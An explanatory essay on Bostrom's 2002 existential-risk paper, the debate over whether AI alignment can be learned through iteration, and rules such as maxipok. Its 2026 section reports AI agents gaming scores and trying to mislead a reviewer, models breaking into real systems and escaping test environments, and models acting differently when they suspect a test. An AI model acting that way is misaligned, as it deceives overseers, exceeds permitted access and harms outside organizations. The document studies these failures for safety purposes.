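# Responses to existential risk proposed in 2002: differential development, preemptive force, international action, research funding and space settlement

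## What the 2002 paper said and what it recommended

An existential risk threatens the whole future of humanity, through extinction or through a collapse or wrong turn from which people never recover. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and badly designed artificial intelligence. Stories about the end of the world are very old, and scientists campaigned against particular dangers, above all nuclear weapons, throughout the Cold War. But Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, date the study of such risks as a single subject to Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002).

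Bostrom, a philosopher then teaching at Yale, defined "existential risk", listed the dangers he thought most likely and closed with six recommendations. He called for more research, for example, but also argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that refuses to regulate a technology that could kill everyone.

### From a talk to a paper

The paper began as a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, California, on 20–22 April 2001. The Future of Humanity Institute recorded the talk's title in 2015 as *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong*. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded Foresight in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology for building objects to atomic precision with tiny programmable machines. Drexler opened both full days of the gathering, according to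 its programme (Foresight Institute, 2001), and Bostrom spoke at one of the smaller special-interest sessions. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note to Foresight's readers, Bostrom said he had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology and wondered whether the text could be expanded into a white paper for the institute.

On 12 May 2001 Bostrom (2001) posted a draft, by then titled *Existential Risks*, to the Extropians mailing list. The list was an online forum for transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing. He was due to speak again in June at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. Prengel (2001) announced the conference in *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*, which also listed wearable computers and plans for a German cryonics facility as subjects. The abstract of the May draft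 named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence as threats. Bostrom added a mention of nuclear war before the peer-reviewed version came out on 1 March 2002. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a publication of the World Transhumanist Association, which he had co-founded four years earlier.

Many of these readers already knew "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," a gloomier essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy urged people to give up the most dangerous work in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetics. Bostrom's later essay *A history of transhumanist thought* summarizes the replies: a ban was unrealistic, would deprive the world of great benefits, and might drive the work underground or into less careful countries. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Joy for discussions. He shared Joy's alarm but disagreed with his remedy,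 partly because of how he defined the problem.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people a bad outcome would affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. An endurable risk leaves its victims able to recover or to cope. A terminal risk kills them, or cripples for good their chance of living the sort of life they want. The result is a grid of six boxes, which he filled with these examples:

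| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The definition of existential risk excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. It also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though that would be terminal for the cities attacked. An all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified. The definition also covers futures in which nobody dies early but humanity remains permanently far below its potential.

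Probability is a third dimension of the scheme, by which Bostrom meant the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. The first atomic bomb test counts as an existential risk on this view because some people at the time feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know it could not.

He then divided existential disasters into four classes, with names that play on a line of T. S. Eliot's:

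- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but something permanently prevents it from developing into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with far greater minds, bodies and lifespans than people have now.
- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
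- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything that people value.

Three of these four definitions depend on the transhumanist ideal. If technology stopped advancing for good and people lived on in comfort at the level of 2002, Bostrom would class the result as a crunch, and so as an existential disaster. He concluded that there is no chance of avoiding such a disaster without technology, and some chance with it. A broad and permanent version of Joy's proposal would therefore fail by definition to prevent existential disaster, whether or not a ban could work. Readers who do not share the ideal can still worry about bangs, and most of the six recommendations make sense for that reason alone.

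Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's outlook to transhumanism and total utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it increases the sum of well-being in the universe, including by adding happy people to it. The transhumanism is plain in the paper's definitions. The utilitarianism is harder to find in the 2002 text, and for it Beard and Torres draw on an article Bostrom published a year later. They call his definition of existential risk perhaps the most canonical one to date. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) proposed what he considered an improvement on the 2002 paper's four classes of risk.

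### The dangers and the odds

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. First was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone malicious releases self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that eat or poison the living world. Nuclear war was second. Third was the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation and its operators shut it down, followed by a badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered disease. Natural pandemics were ninth, asteroids and comets tenth, and runaway global warming last of eleven. He offered this order tentatively, as a starting point for discussion.

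Superintelligence means a mind or system far more capable than humans in almost every field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine and argued that it could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better machines. Bostrom worried about the machine's goals. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the work of preventing this by making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. In 2001 Bostrom's circle used the phrase "Friendly AI", which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used for an AI safe for humanity. Bostrom lists flawed superintelligence again among the shrieks, because a machine with the wrong goals might rule the future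 without wiping out intelligent life.

Bostrom wrote of the overall chance of an existential disaster that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He said the chance could be estimated directly, by assigning a probability to each disaster and adding them up, or indirectly, from general clues. One such clue is the absence of any visible alien civilization, which could mean that technological societies tend to destroy themselves. But he published no calculation and set no date by which the disaster would come. He called the figure a subjective opinion, and it deserves no more weight than that. His case depends little on it, since he thought that even a probability of about 1% would justify very serious attention.

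Bostrom judged that the greatest risks over a couple of centuries come from advanced technological civilization itself, a view that matters to the remedies he proposed. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no comparable record of surviving nanotechnology. Bostrom saw a weakness in this argument. Only survivors can look back, so they will find a record of survival however dangerous the past was. He therefore based his conclusion on the particular dangers he had listed and left open whether the record adds any support.

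### Why ordinary precautions would fall short

Bostrom argued that familiar ways of managing risk would not work for existential risks. People usually learn safety by trial and error, but no one would be left to learn from an extinction. Societies developed their institutions, moral norms and security policies in response to other dangers, such as wars, epidemics and industrial accidents. People may also find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster they have never seen.

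Another reason is economic. Protection from existential disaster is a global public good, which means that nobody can be excluded from it and one person can benefit without leaving less for others. If one country pays to deflect an asteroid, it also saves all the countries that paid nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and the world buys too little protection. Markets do not correct this, because a seller cannot withhold the benefit from people who refuse to pay.

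The remaining reason is that an existential disaster would take away the future of people not yet born as well as that of everyone alive. This multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on whether, and how much, one discounts future benefits.

Early in the paper, Bostrom concluded that countermeasures may have to be international, and that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

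### The six recommendations

He called his recommendations tentative. In the order of the paper, they are:

1. **Raise the profile of existential risks.** Scholars should study particular dangers, and the ethics and policy around them, and the public should know enough to debate what to do.
2. **Create a framework for international action.** Countries should share the cost of protection fairly if they can, and should in any case act together, since laws in most countries give little safety if a few others press ahead.
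3. **Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action.** Where consensus fails and the danger is extreme, a powerful state or a coalition may have to act without the consent of others, if necessary by force.
4. **Pursue differential technological development.** Governments and researchers should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.
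5. **Support programmes that directly reduce specific risks.** These include surveys of near-Earth asteroids, an independent watchdog for hazardous physics experiments, and better monitoring and containment of epidemics.
6. **Follow "maxipok" as a rule of thumb.** People who want to help humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

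The call for research is based on what later writers call neglectedness, the idea that when few people work on a problem, another researcher or dollar should achieve more. Bostrom also used the word "preemptive" broadly. In its narrow sense, it describes force against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force meets a danger that is expected but not imminent. His example was a country that goes ahead with a hazardous technology without enough regulation but has not yet attacked anyone. Using force against it would be closer to prevention.

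Nanotechnology was the main example for several of these proposals. Drexler had suggested defending against hostile replicators with an "active shield", a worldwide system of nanomachines that would find and destroy them. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a shield, so he expected a period of vulnerability between the arrival of the weapon and the deployment of an adequate defence. International regulation, and force if regulation failed, would protect the world during that period. Differential development would shorten the period or, at best, produce the defence before the weapon.

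Some of Bostrom's remedies are in tension with the dangers he described. He listed a misguided world government among the crunches and a repressive global regime among the shrieks, but he also wanted an integrated international security system and more surveillance. He knew dictators could abuse surveillance, but still judged it worth promoting on balance.

Bostrom wrote the recommendations before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a note to the published version, he observed that American defence priorities had since shifted in the direction he favoured, towards counter-terrorism and civil defence. In December 2001 he gave a shorter action plan in an interview, Nanotechnology Now's *Nick Bostrom* (2001). He covered much of the same ground but was franker about who would do the enforcing, which would ideally be a world federation but in practice perhaps a coalition of the most powerful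 nations under American leadership.

Neither the six recommendations nor the December plan includes space settlement. The 2002 paper mentions colonization as a possible source of danger and as part of the puzzle about aliens. Other people, some of them close to Bostrom, proposed settling space for safety. In an August 2001 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that self-sufficient colonies would make the species much less vulnerable to several existential risks, including engineered plagues and nanotechnological war, though huge numbers of people might still die.

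## Whether humanity can learn from its mistakes with existential risks

The failure of trial and error was one of Bostrom's main reasons for acting early, at real cost, against dangers that nobody has yet seen. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People can learn from a disaster only if some of them come through it able to use the lesson.
2. An existential disaster leaves nobody in that position.
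3. So nobody can learn from one existential disaster how to prevent another.
4. A reactive policy, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience, depends on lessons of that kind.
5. Protection must therefore come from foresight, and from a willingness to act and pay before the harm occurs.

The second premise follows from the definition of existential risk, and it also applies to catastrophes other than extinction. Survivors living under a permanent world dictatorship might fully understand what went wrong but would still have no second chance.

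The fourth premise is weaker because people can also learn from smaller accidents, near misses and experiments, which the argument does not cover. Bostrom addressed this in a footnote. Small meteors hit the Earth far more often than large ones, and the same physics applies to both, so astronomers can use small impacts to estimate how often one large enough to kill off humanity should occur. In 1908, a body about 60 metres across felled trees within 40 kilometres of Tunguska, in Siberia, and humanity learned from the impact with bearable losses. But Bostrom added that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

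That last remark is a little too strong, since his own paper contains a partial precedent for engineered disease. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, so the accident showed what genetic changes can do to a disease without endangering anyone. The researchers soon published their work, so anyone who might want to make such a disease could learn from it too. Bostrom doubted that open research could keep this sort of knowledge from spreading, however dangerous it was.

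Predicting a danger does not always prevent it. Bostrom noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. Democracies also find it hard to act before a danger has been visibly demonstrated. Because that demonstration might itself be the existential disaster, Bostrom wanted the public to think through the moral questions in advance. A milder precursor is therefore useful both for teaching specialists and for persuading everyone else.

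Forecasters may also be wrong. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, most of the danger may come from the chance that the calculation contains a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that they put the risk of an experiment at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that their analysis has a serious flaw, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it does, the real risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times their estimate. Trial and error normally exposes such flaws, so a society that can't rely on it should trust its own analysis less, whether that analysis is reassuring or alarming.

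### How many lessons to expect

The best-known defence of learning from error is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means that a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, while resilience means that people try things, make mistakes and get better at recovering. He thought resilience was usually better.

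Wildavsky argued that most improvements in medicine, public health and manufacturing came from trial and error, and that laws that require today's "safest" practice stop people from finding a safer one, according to a summary of his views by Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought. For example, a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may push manufacturers towards a substitute they know much less about. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error* (1979), in which he denied that the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

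Wildavsky also allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. That exception is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which concerns only failures that leave no one able to learn from them and does not require precaution as a general principle. Technologies are harder to judge when most of their failures are small but a few are large.

Suppose a technology fails from time to time, and people survive each failure with probability *q*, independently of the others. If they learn one lesson from each failure they survive, the chance of getting exactly *k* lessons before a fatal failure is *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*), and the average number of lessons is *q*/(1 − *q*).

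| Share of failures people survive | Average number of lessons before the fatal one | Chance that the first failure is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | about 0.1 | 90% |

The average of nine lessons overstates what humanity can typically expect, because a few long lucky runs raise it. With *q* at 0.9, people get six lessons or fewer slightly more than half the time. They also have to notice the failures to learn from them. If they miss half of the survivable ones, the average falls to four and a half.

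In the model, *q* is fixed, which may be roughly right for many technologies. For artificial intelligence, people disagree about whether *q* stays high while systems are weak and then falls sharply once they pass some level of capability. If it does, people could learn hundreds of lessons from weak systems and almost none from strong ones. Avoiding catastrophe with strong systems would then depend largely on whether the early lessons still applied.

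### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of this worry in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with at least the general range of human abilities.) He argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He thought scientists could solve the problem in the usual way if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he argued that they would not get those retries.

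Yudkowsky accepted that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but gave several reasons to expect that this won't be enough. Developers must train a system where mistakes are survivable, then rely on that training where a mistake would be fatal. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so new problems may appear and old ones may return after seeming to be fixed. The most difficult case is a system that behaves well because it has worked out that its developers are checking. Yudkowsky guessed that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear only after this problem had.

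Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced them in weak AI systems, and found solutions that still worked in strong ones. He doubted they could do all of this.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same idea central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They wrote that the main difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after", meaning before and after AI systems become able to take over the world. People can learn from the failures of systems that are too weak to do so, but a bad enough failure after that point would kill the people who could have learned from it. In Yudkowsky's view, even if progress is gradual, developers will still have to apply conclusions drawn from the weaker systems to the ones that could take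 over.

He added examples from engineering history in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. NASA's engineers could not physically repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the system meant for fixing faults ended contact permanently. A decade later NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and built up over eleven months in weightlessness. NASA had experience of earlier probes, ground tests and an excellent grasp of the physics, but the mission still failed in conditions that nobody had fully reproduced on Earth.

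These cases show that careful people can fail at something new, but not how often, since other probes reached Mars and worked. The essay's comparison with lending money supports the argument better. Lending a man ten dollars cannot show whether he is fit to look after a billion, because he can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing. An AI may likewise behave well in a small test because it can tell that little is at stake, whereas a meteor falls the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

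### The case for learning along the way

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, replied to the 2022 essay within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that there will be a first critical try but denied that researchers can learn nothing about alignment before it, and he accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He wrote that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and standards they could not yet meet for understanding the inside of a network. He also saw no reason to expect a single large jump from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training and correcting a system as its abilities grow. He argued that researchers could investigate in advance the kind of deception Yudkowsky described.

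Christiano conceded that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. Trial and error works in ordinary engineering partly because companies lose business when their bridges collapse. He thought the scientific problem with AI was easier than Yudkowsky believes, but the institutional problem was much harder than usual.

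Yudkowsky's 2026 essay denies that he ever thought experiments were worthless. He says they will not teach enough. The distinction matters, and a little arithmetic shows why. Imagine that a safe superintelligence requires ten separate problems to be right the first time, and that earlier work gives a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten is about 60%. At 80% for each it falls to 11%. Experience with weak systems has taught a great deal in both cases. In the second it has probably not saved anyone. (Real problems would not be independent, and a mistake in one need not be fatal, so the figures only show how sensitive the answer is.)

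In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described the dispute as a quantitative one about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and he did not think historical analogies could settle it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued against Yudkowsky's view in similar terms. He expects some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, but thinks that work with weaker systems can reduce it substantially. How much depends on the time available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the next ones. In his opinion, Yudkowsky has listed ways such preparation can fail without engaging with the best reasons to expect it to work.

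The leading AI companies rely heavily on this kind of preparation. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a model, observing how it fails in use, and applying the lessons to the next one. Boaz Barak, a researcher there, defended the idea in a personal capacity in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He objected that the book draws a sharp line between present systems and superintelligence, although abilities have so far grown quickly but continuously, and at different rates for different skills. In the book's story, an AI called Sable develops its own aims while working on hard mathematical problems. Barak did not believe that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after a single 16-hour computing run.

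Barak expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable and trusted than the last. If they were developing hidden aims, some would reveal them, and the failures would get bigger well before any model could kill everyone. People might still explain the failures away and end in disaster, but Barak wrote that humanity would then have failed despite having many chances.

This is the strength of his position but also where it is most vulnerable, because it depends on failures remaining visible. One commenter imagined that AI systems above a certain level of ability could reliably hide their intentions, but that only systems well above that level could take over. Researchers could then study deceptive systems only while those systems were still clumsy, and would have to hope that the lessons applied to competent ones. Barak thinks a system is unlikely to be perfect at concealment while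 still imperfect at its other tasks.

Anthropic's researchers measure a known failure, train it away, check for side effects and repeat the process with the next model, an approach that might be called iterative alignment. The company does not treat success so far as proof that the method will keep working. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, first wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for his colleagues. In it he judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned, but he did not consider the problem solved.

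### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic now lets AI agents do some of this repetitive work. In an April 2026 experiment, it had nine copies of Claude look for ways to use a weaker model to train a stronger one. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method recovered 97% of the performance that the strong model would have gained from correct answers.

In August, a larger test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again,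 for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and did not let the agents copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

They measured progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. For example, a model that rises from 40 to 85 out of 100 has closed 75% of its gap. Across the ten faults, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

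Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. On all seven faults that the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead. The researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, and Chen and colleagues say plainly that it was not a direct contest. But this difference is relevant here because it shows how much repeated tries help. Optimists can take heart from how quickly the agents learned, though Yudkowsky could point out that the researchers lost when they had only one try.

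Every failure in the experiment was survivable by design, so the experiment shows what learning can do when *q* is close to 1 but provides much less evidence about the gap between before and after. The closest it came to testing that gap was a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker system can evidently help to align a stronger one, at least when the difference is small. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the researchers' capability index.

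The monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, though in a few it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans. None of the reported results came from flagged attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Yudkowsky worries most about faults that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them, and Chen and colleagues say agents have nothing to work towards in those cases.

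Accidents provided less favorable evidence. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI had reported nine days earlier that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models were also running without the safeguards that come with released models, as is normal in tests of this kind.

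Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to the faulty set-up, but also judged it misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The assessment did not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took a series of unauthorized actions online.

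Barak's account fits these events quite well. The models failed visibly, in the real world, long before they could do anything irreversible, and the company responded. Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their own records and engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate for eight weeks with wide access to transcripts and staff. But the failures were hard to find, even though the models were not trying to hide them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 test transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. Failures that are only partly noticed are less useful than the simple formula suggests.

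Once developers know of a fault, they can train it away and test again, but the new score can mislead them if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in 40% of trials, and after more training the next version does so in only 3%, the kind of improvement that supporters of iterative alignment hope for. If the new version suspected a test in 95% of trials and never misbehaved in those, then it misbehaved in 60% of the trials it took to be real, which the 3% rate alone would not reveal.

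However, Mythos 5.2 also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version had considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of its alignment tests. As an illustration, if the same share held in Anthropic's sandbox and the model never misbehaved when it considered that it might be in a test, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean that it misbehaved in about 78% of the remaining cases. Nothing suggests that the true figure is close to that, but the overall rate alone cannot rule it out. If models also get better at recognizing tests, better scores will be weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

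In the hacking incidents, models did harm in the real world after their operators had told them it was a simulation. Yudkowsky fears the reverse, a model that behaves well as long as it thinks it is in a simulation. In both cases, a test is a poor guide to how a model will behave outside it. This is the best support that the events of 2026 give to his side, but it falls well short of showing that any current model is waiting for a chance to do harm.

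### What could settle the disagreement

Barak asked his critics in 2025 whether any evidence from current systems would change their expectations. One said he would need to see either near-zero failure on safety tests within the models' abilities or a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. He admitted that even the second would probably not change his overall view. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work has drawn accusations that it will destroy the world, call the book's case unfalsifiable. The charge has some merit, because nobody would survive to record the one observation that would prove Yudkowsky right, and anyone who accepts his argument can dismiss good news as coming from before the gap.

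However, the two sides expect different things to happen on the way there. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecasting system to predict the faults of the next generation of models from what is known about the present one. Before each release, developers could publish these forecasts and the fixes they expect to hold, then check the results. If Barak and Christiano are right, the forecasts should stay fairly accurate as capability rises, and the fixes should keep working with modest changes. Yudkowsky's account implies that new kinds of failure will keep appearing without being forecast and that old ones will return.

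Concealment would need a separate trial, because a fault that stays hidden cannot show that a forecast was wrong. Researchers could train a harmless secret aim into some models in each generation and ask investigators to identify those models. The models would have to be unable to distinguish the test from ordinary use, which is already difficult to arrange. If the detection rate held steady as the models became more capable, Barak would have good grounds for expecting advance warning of trouble. If it fell towards chance while the models were still too weak to take over, developers would learn at what point a clean record becomes very weak evidence of safety, while they could still do something about it.

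## Rules for deciding about risky technologies: precaution, proaction and maxipok

When people may not survive their first serious mistake with a technology, they have to decide about it in advance, usually on poor evidence. Governments often turn to the precautionary principle, which began in German environmental policy and spread through international treaties in the 1980s and 1990s. Many transhumanists thought it would cause stagnation, and in 2004 one of them wrote a rival, the proactionary principle. Bostrom's maxipok rule, proposed in 2002, is neither precautionary nor proactionary.

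### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has no single agreed text, and its versions differ a good deal in strength. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. They agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version still leaves officials free to weigh the costs.

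The Wingspread statement, drawn up by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners in Wisconsin in the late 1990s, is much stronger than the Rio wording. Its signatories wanted precautions against any threat to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or permanent. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and they did not mention cost. If a new pesticide might harm bees, the Rio wording would let regulators restrict it before the evidence was complete, provided the likely damage was bad enough to justify the expense. Under the Wingspread wording, the manufacturer would first have to make the case that the pesticide was safe.

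In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Bostrom accepted what he called the "core wisdom" of the precautionary principle, that people must act on their best present estimate of a risk. His 2013 paper illustrates this with an empty cave, which is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. But he thought that stronger versions of the principle, such as those about the burden of proof, easily become too simplistic.

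His own proposal for nanotechnology looks rather like strong precaution, since countries would have to accept strict controls before going ahead. But he based the controls on a specific judgement, that destructive replicators would be easier to build than a defence against them. The case for the controls would fail if that judgement were shown to be wrong.

### Why Bostrom rejected maximin

Decision theorists have a more exact rule for very cautious people, called maximin, which is to choose the act whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Bostrom objected that no act makes extinction impossible. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, for instance, and a collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. Every act therefore has extinction as its worst case, so anyone who applied maximin strictly would choose the act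 that let people enjoy themselves most beforehand.

This defeats only the strict maximin rule. A planner could ignore outcomes below some tiny probability and apply maximin to the rest, but would need to justify that threshold. Bostrom also exempted the maximin principle in John Rawls's theory of justice, a different principle that concerns the worst-off members of a society.

His alternative, maxipok, ranks acts only by the chance that humanity avoids existential disaster. The argument for it rests on how many people could live in the future. In 2013, Bostrom conservatively assumed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which allows 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save 10^8 lives on average. Almost any other good deed is small by comparison, so Bostrom concluded that humanity's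 survival should be the dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humanity. In both papers he called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because people have other moral aims too.

These rules can conflict. In an invented example, a government has to choose one of three policies. The values are in arbitrary units, and if humanity dies out, they include only the good things people enjoyed before extinction.

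| Policy | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity dies out | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party: spend everything now | 20% | 10 | 50 | 42 |
| Guard: restrict the technology tightly | 1% | 2 | 60 | 59.4 |
| Develop: build it with safeguards | 5% | 5 | 100 | 95.3 |

A government following maximin would choose to party, because that option's worst case, 10, is the best of the three. Under maxipok, it would choose to guard, which gives a 99% chance of survival. If it maximized expected value, it would choose to develop.

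Adding 10,000 units to every outcome in which humanity survives, to represent the value of the long future, raises the expected value of Guard to about 9,959 and that of Develop to about 9,595. Guard, the policy maxipok recommends, now also has the higher expected value. Maxipok approximates expected value well when the long future is worth far more than anything at stake today and all futures in which humanity survives are worth roughly the same. Philosophers have recently challenged the second condition, while transhumanists had earlier made the simpler objection that caution gives up too much.

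### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who chaired the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization, drafted his alternative after a meeting the institute held in 2004. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Foresight's co-founder Christine Peterson. The first version of More's *The Proactionary Principle* has seven clauses, which in shortened form are:

1. Freedom to innovate is valuable, so the burden of proof falls on people who propose restrictions.
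2. Judge risks by the available science, and not by popular perception.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological and natural risks alike, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Estimate what people would lose by abandoning a technology, and the risks of whatever would replace it.
6. Consider restrictions only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable. Give less weight to harm that people could adapt to, and keep the restriction in proportion.
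7. In choosing among restrictions, put people before other species, health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible harm before passing harm.

By November 2005 the list had grown to ten. A later draft of *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005) added, among other things, openness to everyone affected and a trigger for reviewing each decision once conditions might have changed.

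More believed that precaution, if widely applied in the past, would have deprived people of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. One version he attacks would forbid developing any technology until science had proved it harmless. He gives no source for this version, which is stricter than either Rio or Wingspread and so easier to attack. He is more persuasive about the harm that restrictions do. Richer countries tend to have healthier citizens, so a rule that slows growth to prevent a small, speculative danger may kill more people than it saves.

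Irreversible harm appears only at the end of the last clause, and More does not say how much weight it should have. This is a gap for existential risks. In 2004 a hostile nanomachine was a hypothetical, distant and uncertain danger, so it ranked lower under three of More's priorities and higher under one. Clause 6 partly makes up for this because nobody can adapt to extinction, so the harm would count in full. But a regulator would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of extinction was "significant". More's text could support either answer, though Bostrom would have said yes.

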